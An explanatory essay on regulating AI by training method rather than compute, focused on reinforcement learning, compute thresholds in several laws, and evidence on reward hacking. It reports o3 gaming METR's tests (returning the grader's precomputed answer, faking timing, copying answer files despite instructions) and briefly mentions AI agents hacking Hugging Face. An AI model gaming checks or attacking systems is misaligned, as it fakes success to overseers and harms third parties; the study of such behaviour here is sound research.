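# Regulating how AI models are trained rather than how much compute they use: the case of reinforcement learning

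## What does it mean to regulate how a model is trained?

Most laws on advanced AI apply to a model once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train it, exceeds a set amount called a compute threshold. Such a law is a scale rule, which depends on how much computation the developer used, whatever the computation was for. A method rule depends on the training technique, and may require, limit or forbid a technique or attach duties to its use. The technique at issue here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model repeatedly attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

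Suppose two developers each use 10^26 operations to train a language model. One uses nearly all of them to train the model to predict text. The other uses half for that and half for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and a program scores the results. A compute threshold treats the two models the same because their totals are equal, which raises the question of whether the law should also consider how they were trained.

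In 2024, RL-heavy models were still almost hypothetical. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the compute for later fine-tuning at around 1% of the compute for the initial text-prediction stage. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%, and they advised regulators to count only the initial stage. In February 2026, the software company Cursor announced a coding model whose later training had used more compute than the initial stage, according to its *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The balance between the two stages affects what a model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and Lorica credits RL with much of the gain.

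### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large corpus of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

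Everything after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and the model learns to imitate them. The examples might be worked solutions to maths problems or, in an illustration from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large collection of radiological images. RL usually follows. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both fit the model to a fixed body of outside data, while in RL the model learns from its own output (*RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, 2026).

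The examples for supervised fine-tuning exist before training begins, so an inspector can in principle search them for bad ones. In RL, the behaviour that training will strengthen does not exist until the model produces it, but an inspector can examine the RL environment beforehand, meaning the task, the tools for attempting it and the program or judge that gives the score.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, often comes last. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes a smaller "student" model learning to mimic a larger "teacher", which can give the student more capability per operation than ordinary pretraining.

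Developers often mix these stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did so. The company applied RL directly to a base model, without any example answers. The model's accuracy on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For the version meant for people to use, DeepSeek first collected a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran RL, returned to supervised fine-tuning, and ran RL again to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Finally, it distilled the result into several smaller models. A law that referred to "the RL stage" would have to account for two such stages in this model, with supervised fine-tuning between them.

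### One update, step by step

A model might be given the task of writing a function that gives the weekday for any date. A test program checks the function on five dates, and the test file is in the model's working folder. The model makes eight attempts, which researchers call rollouts, and two pass. One implements the rules of the calendar. The other just lists the five test dates with their correct weekdays, so it doesn't work for any other date. Programmers call this special-casing the tests.

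The training software then does the following.

1. It records a score of 1 for each attempt that passes the tests and 0 for each that fails.
2. It takes the mean of the eight scores, which is 2/8, or 0.25.
3. It subtracts the mean from each score. A pass comes out at 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a failure at 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. This number is the attempt's advantage.
4. For each attempt, it works out which small change to the parameters would make that attempt more probable, multiplies the change by the advantage, and applies the average over all eight. Passes become more likely and failures less likely.

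The calendar function and the list of five dates both get an advantage of +0.75, because the calculation ignores how an attempt passed the tests. The advantage applies to every token of an attempt, so the lines in which the model opened the test file and copied out the dates also become more likely. Copying the dates is reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want "if they understood". The qualification matters because a designer who sees only the scores would count both attempts as successes.

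The most common algorithm in practice, Group Relative Policy Optimization, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores (analysed in Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). Here the standard deviation is 0.43, so the passes move to about +1.73 and the failures to about −0.58. The division changes how much this task counts relative to other tasks, but the honest pass and the special-cased one still receive exactly the same advantage.

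Bay and Yearick also show that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores, since every advantage is then zero. On a set of 215,608 maths problems, they put the share of such groups at 44% when the model makes eight attempts at each problem. A shortcut can therefore be the only thing the model learns from a task that is too hard for it. If seven honest attempts at the weekday task fail and the eighth special-cases the tests, the mean score is 0.125 and the shortcut's advantage is +0.875. Without the shortcut, all eight attempts would have scored zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

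One update changes a model very little, so a shortcut has to appear repeatedly, and keep being rewarded, before it becomes a habit. DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates on its first reasoning model, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or more than five million attempts in total. With that many attempts, a shortcut could be rewarded often enough to become a habit, but only experiments can show how often this happens and whether the habit spreads to other behaviour.

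### Kinds of reinforcement learning

The weekday task is a case of outcome-based RL, which scores only the final result. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model this way, rewarding it for correct final answers, with a bonus for using the required format. To check code, a program ran it against a set of test cases. Outcome-based RL is attractive because no person has to read the attempts, and the model can find methods that no person would have demonstrated. DeepSeek skipped the example answers because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back.

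In process-based supervision, an overseer scores the steps the model takes. If the overseer of the weekday task reads the code and gives the list of dates a 0, the mean falls to 0.125, so the honest solution gets +0.875 and the list gets −0.125. With the same algorithm and the same eight attempts, the model now learns to avoid special-casing rather than to use it.

Training now depends on what the overseer notices, and scoring each step is not enough by itself. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them, with a separate reward at each step. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass, because this made the second reward easier to earn. Their remedy is to stop rewards from later steps counting towards earlier ones. Each step earns only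 its own immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, made without seeing the outcome.

RL from human feedback is so named because the score is based on which answers people prefer. Developers commonly train a separate reward model to predict those preferences and score answers at scale. In practice, the preferences can also come from a model. DeepSeek built its reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers, which it compared using another DeepSeek model. Scoring by preference can also go wrong, since models may learn to tell users what they want to hear, as Farquhar and colleagues note.

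Agentic fine-tuning is defined by its tasks, which take many actions with tools, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large codebase. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor took an open base model, Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on a code-heavy mix of data, and then ran large-scale RL in close imitations of real sessions with its product. A developer can also do agentic fine-tuning without RL, by training the model to imitate recordings of successful sessions.

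These labels overlap because they describe what is scored, who scores it and what the task is. Training a coding agent with rewards for passing tests, for example, is both outcome-based RL and agentic fine-tuning. A statute that used the term "reinforcement learning" would cover every variety, including desirable ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to write code, solve science problems and be "helpful, honest, and harmless". A limit on all RL would therefore restrict some safety training as well as training on coding tasks.

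### What a rule can target, and what it can do

A rule on AI models can target the amount of some input, the training technique, or the resulting behaviour or capability. The input is usually compute, but it can also be money. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. A rule aimed at results might apply to any model that scores above a certain level on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.

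*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, lists four possible bases for a threshold: the size of the developer, the cost of the model, the model's measured properties, and its impact once in use. Training technique is not among them. One reason may be that a threshold needs a number, and whether a developer used reinforcement learning is a yes-or-no question unless someone specifies how much and what kind.

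A rule could also combine a compute threshold with a condition on how a model is trained. President Biden's now-defunct executive order on AI is a loose precedent. It set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That lower threshold depended on the content of the training data, but a legislature could write a similar provision for models whose developers rely heavily on RL.

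A rule that singles out a training technique can do four things with it. The mildest is to make its use trigger certain duties. For example, a developer that spent more than a certain amount on RL with tools might have to test the model for reward hacking before release, but could still train it however it liked. Compute thresholds already work this way. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls them "a regulatory trigger".

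A rule can also require disclosure. The most developed version comes from Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022). *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* argues that the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, whereas the risks of RL come from how designers specify the task, so review has to begin before training. In a Reward Report, designers record what feedback the system receives, which performance measures they considered, why they chose the rewards they did, and when they will revise the report. The paper covers video recommendations, self-driving fleets and power grids, but the same kind of report could be written for the weekday task. It would state that the score comes from five tests and that the model can open the test file, and a reviewer could object to that before the model makes any attempts.

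A cap allows the technique up to a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them name compute thresholds, but only Scher's gives a figure for post-training. It would prohibit post-training above 10^23 operations, alongside a general prohibition on training above 10^24. This cap is partly a scale rule, because it counts operations, and partly a method rule, because it counts only those used in post-training. It covers supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. Caps can also apply to pretraining. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL.

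The last option is to ban some or all uses of RL. A partial ban might cover RL on tasks that run for weeks, or RL used to build long-term planning agents, which are systems that choose actions for their effects over a long period.

How good the signal has to be depends on which of these a legislature wants. Heim and Koessler advise pairing crude measures of risk with cheap, provisional requirements and reserving costly requirements for better measures. Their advice was about compute, but it applies equally well to training techniques. If a disclosure rule covers a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra paperwork, whereas a ban would make the developer give up the model.

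### When a rule tracks risk

A rule tracks risk if it misses few dangerous models, catches few harmless ones, and uses a signal that comes early enough to act on.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for a training threshold to be effective. Advanced models must need large, monitored computing clusters, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must remain non-dangerous. For a rule on training methods, the equivalent of the second condition is that models whose developers avoid the regulated technique must remain non-dangerous. Distillation puts this in doubt, because a student model can learn by imitation what its teacher learned by RL.

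Covering harmless models is at least as much of a problem. RL has uses unrelated to advanced language models, such as traffic control and electricity supply, and it is now a standard stage of language model training. A rule that applied to any model trained with RL would cover nearly every chatbot on the market. To be selective, the rule would have to specify an amount or kind of RL.

Heim and Koessler explain the case for compute as a chain in which more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Because every link is loose, they call compute "a very crude proxy". RL might indicate danger by the same route, by making models more capable. If that were the only reason for concern, legislators could keep their scale rules and give more weight to operations used for RL. The case for a separate rule on training methods requires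 the further claim that, at a given level of capability, RL makes a model more likely to pursue results in ways nobody wanted. The special-cased attempt illustrates this claim on a small scale, and the main empirical dispute is whether the claim holds for real models.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that developers can estimate training compute before they start, whereas test results arrive only after development and evidence of impact only after release. Training technique also seems possible to assess early, because developers plan their RL environments in advance. Regulators could naturally step in between pretraining and RL, a point that a running total of operations does not mark. This advantage shrinks when different companies carry out the two stages. Cursor ran its RL on Kimi K2.5, a base model that was already openly available, so asking the makers of Kimi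 K2.5 about their own training plans would have told a regulator little about Cursor's plans.

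## How well does total training compute track what a model can do?

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

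Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, the total includes compute used for methods intended to enhance a model's capabilities before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" (quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds*). RL is not on the list, but RL on coding tasks plainly fits the description. RL that only teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify, since its purpose is not to add capability.

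The threshold creates a presumption that a provider can try to rebut, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its benchmark results or number of users. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor's Composer 1.5 would be well over that fraction, because its later training used more compute than its pretraining.

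President Biden's October 2023 order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and required companies to report both planned and ongoing training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order did not specify which stages of training to count. Epoch AI describes the standard approach as adding pretraining and post-training compute, and notes that the order left out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

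California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, kept the figure of 10^26 operations and added a definition of what counts toward it. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". So a compute-based rule already names RL, but only as part of the total, in which one operation of RL counts the same as one operation of pretraining.

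A company that trains a model above California's compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it is a "large" frontier developer and must publish a safety framework as well. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, removed foundation models below the compute threshold, and took away a power the Attorney General would have had to make adjustments by regulation. The state's Department of Technology can recommend a new threshold each year, but only the legislature can adopt one.

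The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by distilling one of those, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A small student model could therefore be covered because of its teacher, even if its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Before Governor Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois has since passed its own law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

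| Law | Threshold | How later training counts | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Included if meant to enhance capabilities | Commission can designate smaller models |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Not spelled out | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning and RL included | Heaviest duties need $500 million in revenue |
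| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | Distilled versions of covered models included | Compute cost of $100 million, or $5 million for distillation |
| California AB 1 (proposed) | 10^25 | Revises SB 53 | Heaviest duties need $100 million a year in frontier research spending |

None of these thresholds depends on the training technique, but Annex XI of the EU Act requires providers to document it. Their technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request, must cover the training methodologies and techniques, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". For a model trained by RL, a full account of that last item would have to describe the rewards. That comes close to the Reward Report that Gilbert and colleagues proposed, except that the provider need not publish it and no further duty depends on its contents.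 SB 53's public reports cover matters such as intended uses and risk assessments, but not training technique.

The last row of the table is the newest. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026, and the bill would lower California's threshold to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the text in *RTFB* (2026). It follows recommendations from the governor's experts. They want independent testing through every stage of training and a power to cap AI systems that design their successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

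AB 1 is partly motivated by a problem with incident reporting that is unrelated to compute. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold depends on the kind of incident and the harm it causes, so a lower compute threshold would not have made the hack reportable. AB 1 also widens the definition of a reportable incident.

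### The case for counting operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler defend compute mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. They concede that a direct estimate of risk or a thorough test of capabilities would be a better guide to danger, but both are much harder to obtain than a count of operations, which is also available before training starts.

An NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI training, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9×10^20 in a week. A developer would need about 530,000 chip-weeks to reach 10^26 operations, which is roughly 10,000 chips running at full speed for a year. Real training runs well below full speed, so it would take more chips or more time. A cluster of that size is hard to hide, and a cloud company that rents it out can confirm how much of it a customer used without learning how the customer's model works. Training also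 costs more as compute increases, so a compute threshold avoids burdening small companies and university groups.

Their argument about evasion is more open to question, because it applies only when the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. In that case, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a less capable model, and so gains less from evading it. But a developer who moves operations from pretraining to RL changes the algorithm, and may get a more capable model from the same total compute or less.

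Heim and Koessler left post-training out of the compute count for three reasons. The known scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, described only pretraining. Post-training used too little compute to matter. And downstream companies fine-tune the same base model so often that regulators would have to keep remeasuring it. Researchers have since begun to measure scaling laws for RL, and post-training compute is no longer negligible for models such as Composer 1.5. The third reason still holds, and it has become more pressing as downstream companies do more RL.

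RL compute is also somewhat harder to count than pretraining compute. The usual estimate for pretraining is six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. In RL, the model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, then learns from them, which takes about six. A developer that counted only the learning would miss a quarter of the RL total. If the model learned from only one attempt in four, the developer would miss more than half, because generating the attempts would take eight operations for every six used in learning. A clear legal definition could settle what to count, and the error is small compared with the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26.

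Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as an initial filter, then test the model itself to decide what the developer must do. Epoch AI is more critical of compute but accepts much of this. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute, and a filter needs only to identify those models without predicting how capable each one is.

### Small amounts of reinforcement learning, large gains

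Some training operations add far more capability than others, which is a problem for a filter based on total compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of the company's first reasoning model set to think at length before it answers. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a standard maths collection. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and argues that the same amount of further pretraining would have made almost no difference.

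OpenAI has not published these compute figures, Epoch AI calls its numbers best guesses, and o1 may not have started from GPT-4o. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because o1-high had extra training and also used more computation when answering. Some of the gain came from this second kind of computation, which happens after release and isn't counted by any training threshold, although the extra training is what made it useful.

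DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case because the company described both the base model and the RL it applied. Epoch AI reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 updates. (DeepSeek's own figures are somewhat higher, and its final score comes from a longer run.) Epoch AI estimated that the RL took one-fifth as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek later reported about 101,000 chip-hours for the RL and 2.66 million for pretraining the base model, a ratio of about 4%. Chip time is only a rough measure of operations, but the RL evidently used a smaller share of compute than outsiders had supposed, so the gain per operation was larger. A regulator tracking only total training compute would have seen it rise by a few per cent while the model's AIME score rose five- to sevenfold.

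Both examples come from mathematics and science, where RL works best because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's figures don't show that RL improves a model as much at other tasks, such as running a business or planning an attack.

RL has also been taking up a growing share of total training compute. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, RL that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up in about four to seven months. Such growth cannot last, because once RL occupies most of a developer's chips, it can grow only as fast as the developer acquires more.

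Other uses of compute are counted even less. Epoch AI points out that existing rules ignore the compute used for reward models, even though the results of RL depend largely on how well those models score. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU would count that compute, but the Biden order did not. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K2, used models to generate whole RL environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. A developer can also add capability after training by giving the model tools, as Anthropic did when it built the coding assistant Claude Code around its existing models.

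### New ability, or better use of old ability?

One defence of thresholds based on pretraining compute is that RL only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If so, pretraining compute would still limit what a model can do, and a regulator could treat RL as a way of getting closer to that limit.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared RL-trained models with their base models on maths, coding and visual reasoning, letting each model try every problem many times. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and generally overtook them. The solutions that RL had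 made common already appeared occasionally in the base model's output, and RL had made some other rare solutions even rarer.

A small example shows how both results can be true. A base model solves problem A in 2% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After RL, it solves A in 80% of attempts and B in none, so its average score on a single attempt rises from 1.5% to 40%. But given 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving A and a 92% chance of solving B, while the RL-trained model can solve only A. This is roughly what one would expect, since RL can strengthen only behaviour that turns up in the model's attempts.

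Giving a base model many attempts inflates its score when the answers are easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful reasoning to check that it was sound. Lucky guesses affect their coding results less, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

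Longer training poses a more serious challenge. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) ran RL on a small model for more than 2,000 updates over a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The RL-trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had, and the gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) then tried to explain the disagreement in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what each model's pretraining data contained. RL extended a model's abilities when the tasks lay just beyond what it could already do. On tasks that pretraining had covered well, RL only made the model more reliable, and it could do little with material that pretraining had hardly covered.

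So pretraining affects what RL can achieve, but it does not set a limit that a regulator could calculate from the number of operations. For most legal purposes, the difference between new ability and greater reliability is also smaller than it looks. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack will not sift through 256 answers when there is no quick way to tell which one is right. Reliability matters even more for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. If a training method only made an agent more consistent, raising its success rate on each step from 90% to 99%, its chance of finishing a 50-step task would still rise from about 0.5% to about 60%.

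### What more compute buys

Research on how RL scales suggests that we are unlikely to find a constant number of pretraining operations that equals one RL operation in its effect on capability. If there were such a number, a legislature could multiply RL compute by it and keep its threshold.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on this question. They found that a model's pass rate follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute rises:

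R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate at which the curve flattens out. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, and B is 1. The pass rate is then about 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid, and just under 60% at a hundred times C_mid. The last tenfold increase requires nine times as much compute as all the earlier RL combined and adds about three percentage points.

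The curve also depends on the developer's choices. Khatri and colleagues found that some details of the training recipe change only how fast a model approaches its final level of performance, while others change the level itself. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of compute for RL and reach different levels. With their own recipe, the researchers could forecast the results of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its early part. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate a model's capability in advance, but a regulator would need the developer's data to do the same.

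Other evidence suggests that further gains from RL require far more compute. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, concluded from the slopes of OpenAI's published charts for o1 that RL compute would have to grow about 10,000-fold to match the improvement from a hundredfold increase in thinking time. If that is typical, developers can't keep making gains with as little compute as they used in 2024, and will have to use amounts that a compute threshold can detect. However, Cursor reported in February 2026 that it had scaled up RL twentyfold on the same base model for Composer 1.5 and was still seeing improvement in coding. A developer may be able to delay the point where gains level off by continuing to add new and harder tasks.

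Early in an RL run, one operation can improve a model as much as many operations of pretraining, but near the end it can add almost nothing. Total training compute counts every operation equally, so it understates the effect of early RL and overstates that of late RL.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less, Kaplan wrote in the company's disclosure of 4 December 2026. An Anthropic researcher then confirmed that the figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Yet in early 2025 the company had told the business-school professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger, according to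 a note that the programmer Simon Willison reposted.

A Claude model trained with less compute than SB 53's threshold is not a "frontier model" under the law, however capable it is. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold, so it can still be required to have a safety framework. But the law requires a published report only for new frontier models, not for models below the threshold. Anthropic publishes reports for those models anyway, but another company might not.

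One commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure is consistent with the largest Claude models having exceeded the 10^26 threshold, and guessed that they had. The post itself is gloomier about international agreements, many of which rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need less compute than the agreements' designers assumed, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train them. The same commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody outside the companies knows.

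RL does not explain all of this. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, including better pretraining, with most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Heim and Koessler predicted that better algorithms would weaken the link between any fixed compute threshold and risk, but thought the change might be gradual. The disclosure is a strong reason not to leave a threshold at 10^26 for years. It is weak evidence for a rule about RL in particular, because it does not separate RL's contribution from that of better pretraining.

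Suppose a developer uses 6×10^25 operations to pretrain a model and a tenth as many, 6×10^24, for RL. The total is 6.6×10^25, about a third below California's threshold of 10^26. If the legislature counted each RL operation five times, RL would contribute 3×10^25 and the total would be 9×10^25, still below the threshold. The model would cross it only if each RL operation counted at least 6.7 times.

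Yet a weight of five may be far too low. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pretraining can improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In this example, a fivefold increase would raise the pretraining compute from 6×10^25 to 3×10^26 operations, three times California's threshold. For RL to account for the difference of 2.4×10^26, each RL operation would have to count 40 times, or 190 times at the upper estimate. The right weight for RL alone would be lower, because those estimates also cover other enhancements, but no one has measured how much lower.

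### Ways to repair the threshold

The simplest fix is a lower compute threshold. If it were 10^25, as in the EU Act and AB 1, the model in the example would exceed it several times over before RL began, so it would be covered however the RL was weighed. The Claude models that fell somewhat short of 10^26 would probably be covered too.

The main objection to a lower threshold is that it also covers models that nobody now considers dangerous. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2×10^25 operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that as methods improve, a fixed threshold misses powerful new models that used less compute and still flags older, inefficient ones. Lowering the threshold corrects the first error but makes the second worse. The legislature, which took the power to adjust the threshold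 away from the Attorney General, would also have to lower it repeatedly. Compute also gets cheaper over time. On an H100, a newer chip that might manage 4×10^14 operations per second in practice, 10^25 operations take about seven million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour, which many companies can afford. AB 1 softens the effect by reserving its strongest requirements for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

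Giving extra weight to RL compute would more directly address the weakness that Epoch AI identified. It would also make the threshold partly a rule about training methods, since two models with equal total compute could fall on different sides of it. The weight would be hard to choose. The S-shaped curves imply that it should change during a single run and between recipes, and Epoch AI doubts that anyone understands how the different uses of compute contribute to capability, or how they interact, well enough to build a reliable formula. A high weight would also give developers a reason to describe RL as something else. And a regulator would need to know how a developer divided its compute between stages. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has begun this kind of reporting in general terms.

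A separate threshold for later training would avoid having to choose a weight. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which never became law, set one for companies that fine-tuned a covered model, initially at 3×10^25 operations and $10 million in spending. The RL in the worked example would have used a fifth of that many operations. A lower threshold would cover it but would be just as arbitrary as a weight.

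The third proposal is to regulate large developers rather than measure models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest imposing duties on companies whose spending on AI research and development passes a threshold, possibly $1 billion a year. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods and is easier to look up. The duties would also cover everything the company does, including its use of unreleased models. They would apply whether the company got its results from pretraining, RL or a technique unknown to legislators.

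SB 53 only partly follows this approach, because its revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold. A company with billions in revenue whose models all stayed just below 10^26 would not count as a frontier developer. According to the think tank Brookings, some observers worry that companies will deliberately stay below the compute threshold, or restructure to keep their revenue below $500 million. AB 1's test of research spending is closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, but it is also used in addition to a compute threshold. Which companies SB 53 should cover is still one of the open choices in carrying out the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), another Carnegie publication.

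The chief weakness of rules for large developers is that they miss a small developer with a dangerous model. A start-up could take an openly available base model, spend $20 million on RL that trains it to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and stay far below any proposed spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the most serious risks will probably appear first at the companies that spend the most. That assumption was safe while frontier models needed enormous budgets, but it becomes less safe as the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls.

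## Does reinforcement learning cause reward hacking and wider misbehaviour?

A separate rule on RL needs evidence that the technique makes models behave badly, not just that it makes them more capable. There is good evidence that RL can teach models to cheat. Models that learn to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways, although attempts to repeat the best-known experiment have had mixed results. There is little evidence that more RL leads to more misbehaviour.

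### How often models cheat

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated on some of METR's programming tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the right answer so that it could check o3's work, and o3 wrote a program that found this answer and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, which made it look almost infinitely fast.

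o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on METR's general software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks it cheated more than 43 times as often, which works out at about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks it cheated every time. METR suggests that o3 could cheat more easily on the research tasks because it could read all of the scoring code, though these tasks may also have been harder. Either way, a single cheating rate says little about a model unless one knows the test.

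o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip task fitted what the user intended, and it answered no every time. Instructions made little difference. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's results for another task, on which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer probably intended. METR made only 20 attempts with each prompt, so the difference between 80% and 95% could be chance.

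METR's tests do not change the model's parameters, so o3 must have acquired the habit before testing. METR thinks the habit came from RL, because the test tasks resemble those on which companies train models to get high scores. That is plausible, but METR had no version of o3 trained without RL for comparison.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, came closer to such a comparison. He gave 13 models tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. In one, the model had to find certain entries in a large log file. Doing this honestly takes about eight steps, but o3 found a file of answers meant for the grading software and copied them in two steps. Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

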